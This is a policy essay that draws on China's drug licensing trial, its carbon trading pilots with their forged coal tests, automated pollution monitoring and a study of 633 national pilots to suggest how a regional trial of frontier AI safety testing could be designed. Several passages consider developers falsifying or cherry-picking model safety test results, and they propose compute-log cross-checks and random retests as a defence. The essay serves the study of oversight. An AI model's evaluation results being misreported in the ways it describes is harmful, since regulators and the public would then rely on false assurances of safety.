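Before the trial, only a company with a drug production licence could register a medicine and sell it. A research institute that invented a drug had to transfer it to a manufacturer or build its own plant, according to NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2018). In *The impact of the Drug Marketing Authorization Holder system on sustainable improvement* (2024), Liu, Wang and Huang blame the old rule for weak research incentives, unused drug approvals, surplus factory capacity and unclear responsibility for quality.

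The reform separated the right to sell a medicine from the right to make it. A "marketing authorisation holder" owns the licence for a drug and is responsible for its safety from the first research to the monitoring of side effects. The holder may make the drug itself or pay a licensed factory to make it. The European Union, the United States and Japan already had similar systems, but it was unclear whether Chinese research bodies, factories and inspectors could make one work.

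The change carried risks. Under the old rule, the company responsible for a medicine also controlled its production line. Under the new one, the responsible party could be a research institute with excellent chemists but nobody who had run a factory. If its contractor switched to a cheaper ingredient or skipped a sterility test, the institute might not notice. The inspectors who supervised the institute might also work in a different province from the factory. If patients were harmed, a small institute might be unable to compensate them.

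The detailed plan, the State Council's *药品上市许可持有人制度试点方案* (2016), dealt with these risks in several ways:

- It excluded vaccines, blood products, narcotics, and psychotropic, radioactive and toxic drugs.
- Contract manufacturers had to be in one of the ten provinces and hold a certificate of good manufacturing practice.
- Research bodies and individual scientists needed a guarantor or insurance before selling a drug. For injections, only insurance would do.
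- An injured patient could claim from the holder, the manufacturer or the seller. Whoever paid could recover the money from the party at fault.
- The regulator in the holder's province supervised both the holder and the drug. If the factory was in another province, the two provincial regulators had to inspect it together.

According to its 2016 notice on the trial, the national drug regulator still decided every application after the province gave its opinion, so research bodies in Sichuan and Shanghai had the same final decision-maker.

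### How the legislature suspends a law

The power to suspend part of a national law comes from Article 13 of the Legislation Law, which the national legislature added in March 2015 and renumbered as Article 16 in 2023. Normally the State Council asks for permission to try something that a law forbids. The NPC Standing Committee then passes a decision that sets the subject, places and period of the trial. The suspension applies only to that part of the law and only in those places.

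The NPC Standing Committee's *Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress on Authorizing* (2015) named the ten provinces for the drug licensing trial and gave its aims as encouraging innovation, improving drug quality and providing experience for further reform. The three-year trial began on 5 November 2015, but the State Council did not issue its plan until 26 May 2016, so almost a fifth of the trial had passed before anyone could apply under detailed rules.

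The closing clause of the 2015 decision set out a choice between amending the Drug Administration Law and restoring its old provisions. The law firm Han Kun quotes the clause in its commentary on the reform, *二胎新政和药品上市许可持有人制度*. The clause did not mention an extension, which the Legislation Law has listed as an option only since 2023.

Article 16 does not require a report on the trial, so that duty has to come from the individual decision. The NPC Standing Committee's 2021 decision on the Metrology Law, which follows the usual wording, suspended some provisions of the law in six cities for three years and required the State Council to summarize the experience and report to the Standing Committee. It did not specify what data the report should contain, who should check them or whether the public could read them, so a government could meet the requirement with a list of successes.

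The suspension also could not be fully reversed. Under the State Council's plan, licences issued during the trial stayed valid until their printed expiry date, even if the trial ended first. Few research bodies would have joined without this promise, since a drug takes years to develop. But if the legislature had restored the old rule in 2018, some holders without factories would have remained in business for years.

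### What legislators learned by October 2018

In October 2018, with the deadline approaching, the State Council asked for another year. It reported that the ten provinces had received 1,118 applications for holder status by the end of September, according to National Law Review's *China's Pharmaceutical Marketing Authorisation Holder Mechanism* (2019). Of these, 786 came from manufacturers, 331 from research bodies and one from a scientist who later withdrew. Regulators had approved 186 clinical trials, and applicants had sought permission to sell 122 products.

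These figures show that research bodies wanted the new licence, and that almost no individual scientist was willing or able to take on the liability. Manufacturers, which could already hold licences under the old rule, filed 70% of the applications. National Law Review explains that many companies converted applications they had already made because holder status brought faster treatment. The total therefore overstates how much the trial tested its riskiest feature, a licence holder with no factory.

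The State Council, which had run the trial and was asking to extend it, published figures on activity but none on inspection results, recalls or adverse reactions (harmful effects that appear when patients use a drug). Web searches found no fuller State Council report, though legislators may have seen more than the public did.

Holders would have found it hard to report adverse reactions well at that point. The national drug regulator did not tell them how to report directly until its notice on adverse reactions, which National Law Review dates to September 2018, less than two months before the original deadline. The notice gave holders 15 days to report serious cases and required them to report deaths immediately. Before a trial makes one party responsible for safety, regulators should decide how that party will report harm, or there will be no consistent record to evaluate.

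Supervision across provincial borders was also unsettled. In a 2019 notice on advancing the pilot, issued more than three years after the trial began, the Guangdong drug regulator said it still had to explore the division of work between regulators in different regions, the holder's legal responsibilities, and the quality systems for contract production. Guangdong began to require holders to report regularly on how they managed production. This was useful local learning, but it came after the State Council had given legislators its figures.

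### From the trial to the 2019 law

The central leadership favored national adoption well before the deadline. In October 2017, the central Party and State Council offices told agencies to summarize the trial's lessons, push for a revision of the drug law and aim for an early national roll-out. The official explanation of the draft amendment (2018) cites this instruction as one of its reasons for extending the holder system nationwide.

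The other reason was a scandal over defective vaccines from Changchun Changsheng, a company in Jilin province. After it came to light in 2018, the leadership demanded stricter drug laws. That September, the national market regulator sent the State Council a draft that dealt with both the scandal and the holder system. The justice ministry consulted other departments, local governments and some drug companies, but the explanation mentions no outside evaluation of the trial.

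The trial could not have shown how to prevent the scandal, since Jilin was not a pilot province and the trial excluded vaccines. But the scandal changed the law that incorporated the trial's results. The draft required holders, manufacturers and sellers to keep traceable records, raised fines, and allowed regulators to ban responsible individuals from the industry for life. It also required regulators to check an applicant's quality management and ability to pay compensation before approving a drug. It would therefore be hard to separate the effect of the new licence from that of the tougher penalties by comparing drug safety before and after 2019.

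The NPC Standing Committee considered both the draft law and the request for more time at its session of 22 to 26 October 2018. On 26 October, nine days before the trial was due to end, it granted a one-year extension. Its stated aims were to sum up the experience better and to link the trial to the revision of the law. The extension thus served partly to keep the trial going until the move to a national system that the government had already proposed.

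The Standing Committee adopted the revised Drug Administration Law on 26 August 2019, ten weeks before the extended trial ended, and the law took effect on 1 December. The legislation began as a limited amendment but became a full revision, and the resulting law, *中华人民共和国药品管理法* (2019), has a separate chapter on marketing authorisation holders. From December, every organisation with a drug registration certificate became a holder, responsible for the drug's safety, effectiveness and quality, according to the national drug regulator's 2019 notice on the law.

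Detailed rules took longer. National provisions on how regulators should supervise licence holders' quality and safety duties took effect only in March 2023. The State Council's regulation for carrying out the drug law stayed centred on manufacturers until a revision took effect in May 2026, according to officials quoted by Huanqiu. Companies that held licences but contracted out production had multiplied by then. *MAH制度下中国药品生产企业B证持有人发展现状分析及建议*, a study of such companies from 2020 to March 2025, found problems with their sense of responsibility and their management. Guangdong had worked on supervision across regions during the trial, but Song, Li and colleagues (2024) still called for a system for it in *中国药品监管40年变迁与思考*.

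### Nobody compared safety inside and outside the ten provinces

The trial left most of China under the old rule for four years, and researchers have used those regions as a natural comparison group in studies of innovation.

Liu and colleagues built a comparison for each pilot province from provinces outside the trial, weighted to match it before 2015. They then compared the quality of innovation in the two up to 2019. They found a positive effect, strongest in Jiangsu, Guangdong and Shandong. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Market Authorization Holder (MAH) system on pharmaceutical innovation in China*, compared 73 listed drug companies in the pilot provinces with 61 similar companies elsewhere. Research spending as a share of total assets rose by about 0.54 percentage points more at the companies in the pilot provinces than at the others.

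The yearly results in Zhai and colleagues' study make that gain hard to attribute to the trial. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in 2021 to 2023, after the holder system had spread nationwide. The pilot provinces' early start might explain this, since drug research is slow, but so might other advantages. Nine of the ten provinces are in China's richer east, and before the researchers matched the two groups, the pilot companies were larger and spent more on research.

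Neither study measures whether medicines became safer or more dangerous. That would have required a different comparison, because a drug licensed in Shanghai may be sold in Henan, which was outside the trial. If the drug were faulty, some of the harm would fall on patients in Henan and make the old rule look worse. Researchers could instead have compared medicines made under contract for research bodies with similar medicines made by their licence holders, ideally in the same factories.

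Some of the data should exist, because the State Council's plan required provincial regulators to publish inspection results, penalties and information on how well holders met their duties. But with so few new products, rare outcomes such as recalls would have been weak evidence. Suppose one medicine in a hundred is normally recalled each year and contract production doubled that rate. A hundred trial medicines would then have had about two recalls a year instead of one, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Failed batches and defects found at inspection are more common and would have given an earlier warning.

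### What the deadline achieved

Because the pilot had a deadline, the State Council had to ask the legislature to vote on giving it more time. Without an end date, a temporary exception can become permanent by default. Companies also knew when the pilot would be reconsidered and that their licences would remain valid afterwards.

The deadline did not make the government collect better evidence, and it can't have put the decision much in doubt, because the 2017 instruction was to aim for early roll-out. Extensions are also easy to get. Xinhua's *China extends pilot plan to mortgage rural land rights* (2017) reported that the legislature gave a trial of rural land mortgages another year in December 2017, four days before it expired. The NPC Standing Committee's *Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress on Extending* (2023) extended a trial that lets Hong Kong and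 Macao lawyers practise in nine mainland cities. More time can improve the evidence only if someone uses it to fill a gap. For instance, the drug trial's extra year could have produced a comparison of inspection results if the 2018 decision had required one.

### When there is no AI statute to suspend

The drug law forbade research bodies to hold licences. Lifting that ban benefited them, so the State Council could require them in return to carry insurance, accept liability and submit reports. China has no national statute on frontier AI, though experts have drafted versions of one, and no statute requires companies to get a licence before training a model. The legislature therefore has no similar ban to lift in return for safety tests.

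The missing statute also changes what happens if a trial ends without a decision. When a suspension expires, the old national rule returns, and for medicines that rule was the more cautious one. If a trial duty to test frontier models expired, developers would have no such duty. An AI trial could avoid this lapse by keeping the duty in force for a short fixed period while the legislature considers the results.

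If a local regulation created the duty, its drafters would have to add the deadline and the reporting requirement. They could improve on the drug trial by specifying in advance that the report must cover every test result (including failures), the incidents developers recorded, and the same information from a comparison group.

The CAC could also copy the drug trial's bargain by letting developers update a filed model with less paperwork if they tested it for dangerous capabilities and gave the results to an outside body. Filing is based on agency rules, so the CAC would not need the legislature to suspend any law. But the developers most confident of passing would be the most likely to volunteer, so regulators would learn little from their results about other developers' models.

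If China did pass a national law requiring safety testing, the NPC Standing Committee could suspend that requirement in a few provinces to try an alternative. Developers there might follow a different testing procedure for two years while developers elsewhere followed the statutory one. Evaluators could then give both groups' models the same hidden tests to see which procedure had missed dangerous capabilities more often. Every developer would still undergo a safety check, and if the legislature let the suspension lapse, the national requirement would apply again in those provinces.

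## Carbon trading pilots and the honesty of reported results

Unlike the drug licensing trial, which produced few published figures on safety, China's carbon trading pilots produced plenty of figures on emissions, but their accuracy was hard to judge. Companies reported their own emissions, paid verifiers checked the reports, and local governments wanted their markets to succeed. A regional trial of a frontier AI safety rule could easily work the same way, with a developer testing its own model, a paid evaluator checking the results, and the local government hoping for good results.

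Researchers who studied two of the pilots found no sign of deliberate misreporting. But within a year after the national market opened in 2021, the environment ministry announced that consultants had forged coal tests for power companies and that verifiers had overlooked obvious problems.

### Seven pilots and a national market

In a carbon market, the government issues allowances that each permit one tonne of carbon dioxide. After each year, a company must hand in enough allowances to cover its emissions, and it can sell any left over. A company therefore gains the price of one allowance for every tonne it hides.

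In 2011 the central government chose five cities (Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Chongqing and Shenzhen) and two provinces (Guangdong and Hubei) to pilot carbon trading. Trading began in 2013, and the seven markets together covered about 7% of national emissions. The markets differed a good deal. Beijing's included universities and hospitals, while Hubei's covered only industrial companies, many of them very large.

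The national market opened in July 2021 with about 2,000 power companies, which emitted close to 4.5 billion tonnes a year, according to Reuters' *China slams firms for falsifying carbon data* (2022). It has since added steel, cement and aluminium. By 2026 it covered 3,680 companies and more than 65% of national emissions, according to Xinhua's *China's carbon market expands as annual trading volume hits record high* (2026). All seven pilots were still trading in August 2026, along with a later market in Fujian, according to Yicai Research Institute's *第一财经研究院碳市场月报* (2026).

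Most Chinese power plants calculate their carbon emissions instead of measuring them at the chimney. They multiply the amount of coal they burn by its carbon content, which a laboratory measures from samples. In the national market's first years, a plant without test results had to use a default value that was higher than the actual carbon content of most coal. This gave companies a reason to test their coal, but also a reason to forge the results.

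### What the Beijing and Hubei reports showed

Karplus and Zhang (2017) warned before the national market opened that developing countries often have strong written rules but weak enforcement. In results published in 2019, they and several colleagues used confidential reports from the Beijing and Hubei pilots to compare each company's own emissions figure with the verifier's.

The Beijing sample covered 403 of the 415 organisations in the market, with reports from 2012 to 2015. In Hubei, only 63 of 164 companies had both figures for 2014 and 2015. Many of the others had not submitted a report, because of inattention, lack of skill or weak enforcement by the province. The Hubei results therefore probably describe the province's better-organised companies.

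The researchers measured the gap between reported and verified emissions as a share of the verified figure. If a company reported 95,000 tonnes and the verifier found 100,000, the gap was 5%. In Beijing the average gap fell from 17% in 2012 to 4% in 2014 and 2015. In Hubei it fell from 6% to 5%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

A shrinking gap could mean that companies were reporting more accurately or that they had become better at hiding fraud. Much of the evidence supported the first explanation. The average number of errors per report in Beijing fell from 3.7 to 1.9, mostly because companies made fewer careless mistakes and understood the rules better. Some early errors were too large to be deliberate, such as unit conversion mistakes that inflated emissions up to a thousandfold. Errors in a company's favour also became smaller, which would be surprising if companies were getting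 better at fraud.

Beijing's government assigned and paid the verifiers until the 2015 reports, when it told companies to choose and pay their own. This allowed another test, because companies could now look for a lenient verifier. Fewer than a third of companies changed verifier, and those that did showed no tendency to pick laxer or lower-quality ones.

However, Beijing introduced new checks in the same year. Three independent experts rated each verification report, and the city paid a second verifier to visit about a third of the organisations again. Companies and verifiers may have stayed honest because they expected these checks. The study cannot show what would have happened if companies had paid their verifiers and the city had not added the checks.

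The study also compared companies' figures with their verifiers' figures rather than with actual emissions. If a company and its verifier both relied on the same forged coal test, their figures would match. The researchers acknowledged that the pilots' ability to detect falsification was largely untested.

### Forged coal tests in the national market

The ministry found the forgeries through a special inspection campaign. It had become more concerned about data quality after reports in July 2021 that the consultancy Zhongtan Nengtou had falsified emissions data. Between October and December, 31 working groups examined consultants, verifiers and power companies and checked how they sampled coal, according to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation*.

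On 14 March 2022 the ministry named four firms. S&P Global (2022) gives the fullest account of its accusations:

- **Zhongtan Nengtou**, which helped power companies prepare their reports, forged coal tests and advised clients that had not kept their old samples to make fake ones. Its contracts promised to turn a client's shortage of allowances into a profit.
- **Liaoning Dongmei**, a laboratory, put false dates on tests so that coal samples submitted together appeared to come from separate months.
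- **SinoCarbon**, a verifier, had reports signed by people who had not done the checking, and ignored obvious signs of fraud.
- **Qingdao Xinuo**, another verifier, mostly "walked around and took pictures" on its site visits, and described original test records that did not exist.

SinoCarbon replied that quarantine rules had disrupted its work and that companies had deceived it with false documents. Its defence is partly plausible, since a verifier who sees only paperwork can miss a good forgery. But the ministry said some of the problems were obvious.

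Penalties for false reporting were small. The 2021 rules capped fines at 30,000 yuan, according to Sustainable Investor, although a company that refused to correct its figures could also lose allowances. Pressure for stronger penalties grew as cases of tampering and careless checking multiplied in early 2022, according to China Policy's *cracking down on carbon cowboys*.

The average power company in the market emitted about 2.25 million tonnes a year. If it understated this by 1%, it would need 22,500 fewer allowances. At 50 yuan each, roughly the price in the market's first months, those allowances would be worth about 1.1 million yuan, or 37 times the maximum fine.

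### Whether the pilots had given a warning

The pilots had revealed weak reporting but not fraud. Companies took years to learn to report accurately, a province might not get reports from many of its companies, and Beijing thought second checks were worth paying for. The Belfer Center's *China's National Carbon Market* (2020) predicted data problems before national trading began, citing mismatches between national and provincial figures and a lack of common standards.

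The national market's designers acted on some of what the pilots had shown. They had first planned to cover 14 sectors but started with power alone, so there were fewer kinds of emissions to calculate. They made much less use of Beijing's experience with checking reports a second time. The ministry's inspection campaign served a similar purpose, but it came only after companies had submitted the 2019 and 2020 reports that determined how many allowances they owed.

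The fines were low partly because the ministry launched the market under its own trial measures, and a Chinese ministry can set only small fines in its own rules. They rose only when the State Council issued a regulation in 2024. AI regulators could face the same limit, since the CAC and MIIT also rely heavily on ministry rules.

The Beijing pilot was also a poor guide to how coal power companies would behave. Most of its members emitted between 10,000 and 1 million tonnes in 2012, and some were hospitals or universities with little to gain from a forged report. The average company in the national market had far more money at stake. A trial of AI safety tests on small developers would have a similar weakness. A company whose model has few users loses little by reporting a bad result, but a leading developer might have to delay a product worth billions of yuan.

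### Air pollution readings after officials lost control of them

Local governments can falsify results too. In VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020), the economist Guojun He explains that local officials had a reason to manipulate air pollution figures because central leaders set the targets and cities reported their own progress. China then introduced automatic monitors that sent readings directly to the central government.

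*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used the switch to automatic monitoring, which happened on different days in different places, to estimate how much pollution cities had been hiding. Real pollution should not jump on the day a monitor is automated, so a sudden rise in the reported figure suggests that the earlier figures were too low. The study combined 654 of these comparisons just before and just after a cut-off, which economists call regression discontinuity designs.

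Reported PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, immediately rose 35% and stayed higher. If the new readings were accurate, the old ones had been only about 74% of the true level (1 ÷ 1.35).

In an earlier version of the paper, Greenstone and colleagues found that under-reporting was greater in poorer cities and in those with worse pollution. This fits manipulation better than the possibility that the new instruments simply read higher than the old ones. Officials in the most polluted cities had the most to hide, whereas a difference between instruments would have no obvious connection with income.

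The false readings also affected the public. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation, which suggests that people had been protecting themselves less than they would have with accurate readings.

This study offers stronger evidence about honesty than the carbon comparison because the automatic monitors provided a figure that local officials did not control. No similar instrument measures the danger of an AI model, so a trial would need independent testing. Some details of a test can still be recorded automatically, such as which version of a model the developer tested, when, and how many times. These records would make it harder for a developer to run a test ten times and report only the best result.

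### Records that are harder to forge

After 2022, regulators tried to collect carbon data sooner and closer to its source. The Shanghai environment bureau's *关于全面加强全国碳市场数据质量管理的通知* (2023) requires power companies to have their coal tested within 40 days of the end of each month and to upload the original records to a national platform. This would make it harder for a laboratory to invent a year of monthly tests at once, as Liaoning Dongmei allegedly did for part of its clients' records. But a prompt upload doesn't prove that the sample came from the coal the plant burned.

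Recent cases in ordinary pollution testing, outside the carbon market, show that data can still be falsified before it reaches a computer. In Chongqing, a testing company issued 167 false reports between 2021 and 2023 by swapping samples, changing sampling locations and altering equipment clocks, according to 凤凰网's *重庆一公司伪造167份监测报告，三人获刑！* (2026). Its staff had visited the sites, so the paperwork looked plausible. Investigators compared the sampling records with motorway checkpoints, factory gate logs and data from employees' phones. Three people received criminal sentences.

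In Anhui, officials caught another company after its own records showed two people sampling at four locations within one minute (凤凰网, *安徽省生态环境厅发布2026年第二批生态环境执法典型案例*, 2026). A third company had issued 154 false reports, some after it no longer had a working laboratory.

Investigators relied on records that the suspects had not thought to falsify or could not change. An AI regulator could similarly compare a developer's test report with the computing logs of an outside cloud provider. If the report described 5,000 attempts to get dangerous advice from a model, but the logs showed enough activity for only 200, the regulator would have good reason to investigate.

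### Who checks the checkers

The State Council's *碳排放权交易管理暂行条例* (2024) replaced the ministry's trial measures as the main basis for the carbon market. It bars a firm from both preparing and checking emissions reports in the same province. Companies must publish their emissions and calculation methods, and provincial environment departments must check every report and publish the results. The departments may hire outside firms for the technical review, so the verifier does not depend on the company for its fee.

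This leaves the province with a conflict of interest. Since 2026, the central leadership has graded provincial Party committees and governments on their carbon emissions, under the central Party and State Council offices' *碳达峰碳中和综合评价考核办法* (2026). The grades don't depend directly on the carbon market's reports, but a province that exposes false figures may discover that its companies emit more than it thought, which could hurt its leaders' promotion prospects. Random checks by officials from elsewhere, like those by the ministry's working groups in 2021, would help.

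Public data can also make interference riskier. Ma Jun, who runs a public database of Chinese pollution records, told Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 19 February 2026* (2026) that mayors found it harder to obstruct enforcement once people began reporting violations on social media in 2014. People can see smoke and dirty water, but few could spot a false figure for the carbon content of coal or a misleading safety test of an AI model, so regulators depend more on insiders to report these. In September 2026, five national bodies issued a notice that encourages employees to report fraud in environmental testing and promises to improve rewards for them, according to 每经网's *五部门联合出手* (2026).

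### Fines large enough to matter

Penalties have risen a great deal since 2022. In August 2023 China's top legal bodies made it a crime to falsify carbon emissions data (Caixin, *Falsifying Carbon Emissions Data Is Now a Crime in China*, 2023). Under the 2024 regulation, a company that falsifies its report forfeits its illegal gains and pays a fine of five to ten times their value. If the gains are below 500,000 yuan, the fine is between 500,000 and 2 million yuan. Firms that write or review false reports also pay fines of five to ten times their gains, and the staff responsible may not do such work for five years, or for life in serious cases.

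How well these fines deter fraud depends on how often regulators detect it. Suppose a company gains 1 million yuan by cheating but, if caught, loses that gain and pays a fine of 5 million. Cheating would be profitable on average if the chance of detection were below one in six. At the maximum fine of 10 million yuan, it would be profitable only if the chance were below one in eleven. Criminal charges and a damaged reputation would add to the deterrent, but regulators who inspect almost no companies can't rely on heavy fines alone.

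In August 2026, the State Council's *关于修改和废止部分行政法规的决定* (2026) changed the regulation's fines for handing in too few allowances and for obstructing inspectors, but left the penalties for false data unchanged. A company that misses the deadline for its allowances now faces an immediate fine of 1 million to 5 million yuan. Before 2024, the fine was 20,000 to 30,000 yuan, according to China Daily's *Strict penalties show country’s commitment to emissions cuts* (2026).

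This makes a shortage of allowances more expensive, which is good for the market but also gives a company that cannot afford enough of them more reason to understate its emissions. A strict AI rule would create the same temptation, because developers would have more to gain from hiding a bad test result if it could block a release. The penalty for falsifying results should therefore be greater than what they would lose by reporting them honestly.

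### How common false reports are

The ministry named four firms out of a whole industry in the 2022 cases, which do not show that most carbon reports were false or that results from other pilots are false. Climate Cooperation China reports that in the national market's first cycle, Shanxi province penalised 4 of its 63 companies and Anhui 1 of its 69, while all seven in Hainan met their obligations on time. Some of these penalties may have been for breaches other than false data. Dialogue Earth's *Better data key to success of China carbon market* reports that the European Union's carbon market also suffered major frauds in its early years, before regulators introduced effective controls.

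These figures could understate or overstate the rate of fraud. They leave out undetected forgeries, but inspectors also tend to visit companies they already suspect, which would make fraud look more common than it is. Only random selection can avoid that bias. If inspectors thoroughly rechecked 100 randomly chosen reports and found five false ones, the share of all reports that are false would probably be between 2% and 11%. Chinese regulators do not seem to have published such an estimate for the carbon market, so nobody outside government can tell whether the stricter rules have reduced falsification.

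An AI trial could produce this estimate from the start. With perhaps ten or twenty frontier developers, a regulator could check every company. It could choose a few of each developer's reported test results at random, have an outside team repeat those tests without warning, and publish how often the results disagreed.

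## What 633 national pilots show

Even if every emissions report had been honest, the carbon pilots would have been a poor guide to the rest of China, because all seven were in some of its most developed places. The economists Wang and Yang studied 633 pilots that central ministries launched between 1980 and 2020, and show that pilots are usually in more developed places. They also measure how much extra effort local leaders made, and how far the central government took that effort into account.

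This is the broadest evidence available on how much the Chinese government learns from pilots. Nearly half of the policies never became national, so the evidence does not show that pilots are useless. Most of its measures of success concern economic growth, so its figures do not apply directly to safety rules.

### How Wang and Yang counted the pilots

Wang and Yang searched PKULaw, a database hosted by Peking University's law school, for government documents that contained the Chinese terms for pilots and experimental zones. They found 19,812 documents, 4,399 from the central government and 15,413 from local governments. They grouped these by policy aim. For instance, trials of corn seed insurance, rice insurance and farmer training counted as one pilot on improving agriculture. This gave them 633 pilots, which averaged 19 sites each and were run by 98 central ministries and commissions.

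The database keeps documents that the government later revoked, so failed pilots are still counted. But it leaves out local trials that never won central backing, so a ministry had already judged every pilot in the study promising. Of the 633 pilots, 594 tried policies meant for possible national adoption. The other 39 had regional targets, such as free trade zones at major ports.

The figures below come from the 2021 working paper. Wang and Yang kept its main conclusions in the version that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in July 2025.

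### Four pilots in five ran in richer places

Wang and Yang compared each pilot's sites with places that did not take part, using output per person in the year before the trial. For pilots run in cities or counties, they compared sites only with others in the same province, so the results reflect more than the gap between China's rich coast and its poorer interior.

In 80.7% of pilots, the sites were richer on average than other places, compared with about half if ministries had chosen at random. The income difference was statistically significant at the 10% level in 50.5% of pilots, whereas random choice would have produced about 10%. The pattern was similar for population, total output and local government revenue, and it held when Wang and Yang excluded Beijing, Shanghai and the other cities that rank as provinces.

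Wang and Yang tested several good reasons a ministry might have for starting in a rich city and found little support for them. One is that officials there may be better at running a complicated trial, and another is that the policy may be meant mainly for rich areas. The bias toward rich cities was about the same in pilots run by one ministry and in more complex ones run by several. It was stronger in market supervision, where rules usually have to be uniform across the country, than in agriculture, where they can vary by region. It was also stronger when the government had published no timetable for national adoption, which is when it had the most to learn.

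The table shows how the bias varied among the 594 pilots of national policies. The t-value is the income difference between pilot sites and other places, divided by the difference that chance would typically produce. A value above 2 would rarely arise by chance.

| Type of pilot | Number of pilots | Average number of sites | Average t-value | Share with no significant income difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
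| All national policies | 594 | 19.7 | 2.70 | 48.2% |
| Central government assigned the sites | 324 | 11.8 | 2.53 | 61.4% |
| Local governments could volunteer | 270 | 30.6 | 3.01 | 36.3% |
| Whole provinces as sites | 198 | 4.8 | 1.11 | 72.1% |
| Cities as sites | 260 | 10.6 | 4.30 | 28.9% |
| Counties as sites | 136 | 58.9 | 1.55 | 57.0% |
| Industry and information technology | 27 | 21.2 | 4.00 | 40.0% |

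Wang and Yang conclude that sites were more representative when the central government assigned them. The average t-value for the income gap was lower for assigned sites (2.53) than for volunteers (3.01), but this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a pilot with few sites is less likely to produce a significant result. For the same income gap, a pilot with 31 sites would have a t-value roughly 1.6 times as high as one with 12, and the actual averages differ by a factor of only 1.2. The number of sites alone could therefore explain why the volunteers look less representative.

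Cities were the least representative type of site, and industry and information technology was one of the most biased fields. MIIT's 2026 pilot of AI ethics review was in that field and used cities as its sites.

For a frontier AI safety rule, however, a rich site may be the right one, because the rule would apply to a small number of companies, many of them in rich cities. Positive selection would matter more for rules that every province has to enforce. It could also bias a trial of a frontier rule if a city chose its best-run developers and left out the careless ones.

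### A reform that helped rich counties and hurt poor ones

The trial of county budget powers shows how the choice of sites can mislead. It let provinces bypass cities and deal directly with counties, in the hope of faster growth. In the first two years, the chosen counties were much richer than the others, with a t-value of 9.1. By 2007 the pattern had reversed, with a t-value of -6.2.

Wang and Yang compared each county's growth before and after it joined. Richer counties gained from the reform, while poorer ones did worse. Poor counties that joined early also did worse, so joining early does not fully explain the difference. Wang and Yang estimate that extending the reform nationwide would have had no net effect on growth, because the losses would have cancelled out the gains.

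Judged only on its first two years, the reform looked successful. The later waves included the counties where it did harm, and the government never adopted it nationally. Wang and Yang do not establish that the poor results caused that decision, but the case suggests that extra waves can correct for a bad first choice of sites if they include different kinds of places.

### Careers and connections

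Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias towards rich sites to political motives.

One motive is promotion. Local leaders who took part in a successful pilot had a 22.3% higher probability of promotion, but those in a failed one had no such advantage. This is a correlation, and able officials may be better at both running pilots and winning promotion. Still, an ambitious mayor who sees this pattern has a reason to join pilots and make sure they succeed.

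To test whether ambition affects participation in pilots, Wang and Yang estimated each city leader's chance of promotion from age, rank and time in office. Younger leaders may have much more to gain from a successful trial than those close to retirement. Wang and Yang then compared participation within the same city as its leader's prospects changed. When the estimated chance of promotion was ten percentage points higher, the city took part in about 0.13 more pilots a year, compared with an average of just over one. The estimate is imprecise and barely meets the loosest usual threshold for statistical significance. But the previous leader's prospects had no similar effect, which makes it less likely that something else about the city explains the result.

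Ministries also gave 28.8% more pilots to provinces where a new minister had previously worked full-time. Almost all of this increase came from pilots whose sites the ministry assigned itself. So while central assignment can keep ambitious mayors from volunteering their cities, it leaves room for ministers to favour places they know.

Cities with protests in the previous year were also less likely to become pilot sites, especially when the central government chose the sites. This makes sense if the government wants to protect stability, but it excludes some of the places where a policy would face the hardest test.

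### Local spending rose during trials

A pilot can also mislead if local leaders try harder than usual. To measure this, Wang and Yang matched each pilot to one of six categories of county spending, such as infrastructure or agriculture. If a county joined a farming pilot, they checked whether its agricultural spending rose more than its other spending, and whether that difference was larger than in counties outside the pilot. This method, called triple differences, prevents a general budget increase or a national rise in farm spending from being mistaken for an effect of the pilot.

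Spending in the relevant category rose by about 5% for each additional pilot, and by more where the local leader had better promotion prospects. When a policy later became national, counties that had not been pilot sites showed no similar increase, whatever their leaders' prospects. The pilots had therefore tested policies with extra funding that the rest of the country did not receive.

Leaders with stronger career incentives also produced plans that differed more from what others had done. Wang and Yang found this by comparing the wording of 1,148 local pilot documents with those that other places had issued in earlier waves. New ideas may improve a policy, but a leader who wants to look original also has a reason to ignore a method that already works elsewhere. The study cannot show which happened more often.

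Local leadership can affect results even when cities start from similar positions. In *Governing policy experiments in Chinese cities*, Shen (2025) compares Hangzhou and Xiamen, which took part in the same central climate pilots but differed greatly in how well they cut emissions. She attributes the difference to leaders' priorities and to how well each city's policies fitted together. She also notes that Chinese cities often run several interacting pilots at once, which makes it hard to know which one produced a result.

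In a trial of a frontier AI safety rule, the extra effort might come from added staff more than added money. Suppose a city borrowed ten experienced security engineers from local universities to check developers' tests. If the checks went well, a second city without such engineers could adopt the same rule and still get worse results. A record of who did the checks and how many hours they took would at least show what the second city lacked.

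### Luck made national adoption more likely

The central government could correct for rich sites and extra effort when it judges a pilot. To find out whether it does, Wang and Yang looked for events that could make a pilot look better without improving the policy.

Wang and Yang first looked at revenue from land. Chinese counties earn revenue when they convert farmland for building, and the amount depends partly on how much flat land they have and partly on national interest rates. A change in interest rates may therefore give a flat county a windfall unrelated to any pilot. Using only this part of the variation in land revenue, Wang and Yang estimate that when a site's land revenue doubled in a year, the policy on trial became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national.

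Some pilots got a new local leader after they had begun. If the new leader's career incentives were one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between cases) stronger than the old leader's, the policy became 7.1 percentage points more likely to go national. That is a substantial increase, since about a third of the cases in this comparison ended in national adoption. Changes of leader before the pilot began had no such effect.

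Both results suggest that central officials gave the policy some of the credit for the sites' good fortune. Another possibility is that counties with more money or more ambitious leaders lobbied harder for the policy, and officials gave in to pressure rather than misreading the results. Either way, the decision depended on something other than how well the policy worked.

The land estimate may be less precise than the working paper reports. It rests on 18,464 observations, but every county in a pilot shares the same outcome, because the policy is either adopted nationally or not. The paper allows for similarities among counties in the same province, but not for the outcome shared by counties in the same pilot.

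Wang and Yang also found that pilots with less representative sites were more likely to lead to national adoption, especially when the government had set no timetable in advance. They call this evidence only suggestive. The pattern could arise because testing in rich places hides a policy's weaknesses, or because ministries test their most promising policies there.

### How a 10% gain becomes 2.6%

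If pilot results are inflated, a policy's effects should be smaller when it reaches other places. Wang and Yang found that the average effect on local growth was 74% smaller in other places after national adoption than at the pilot sites.

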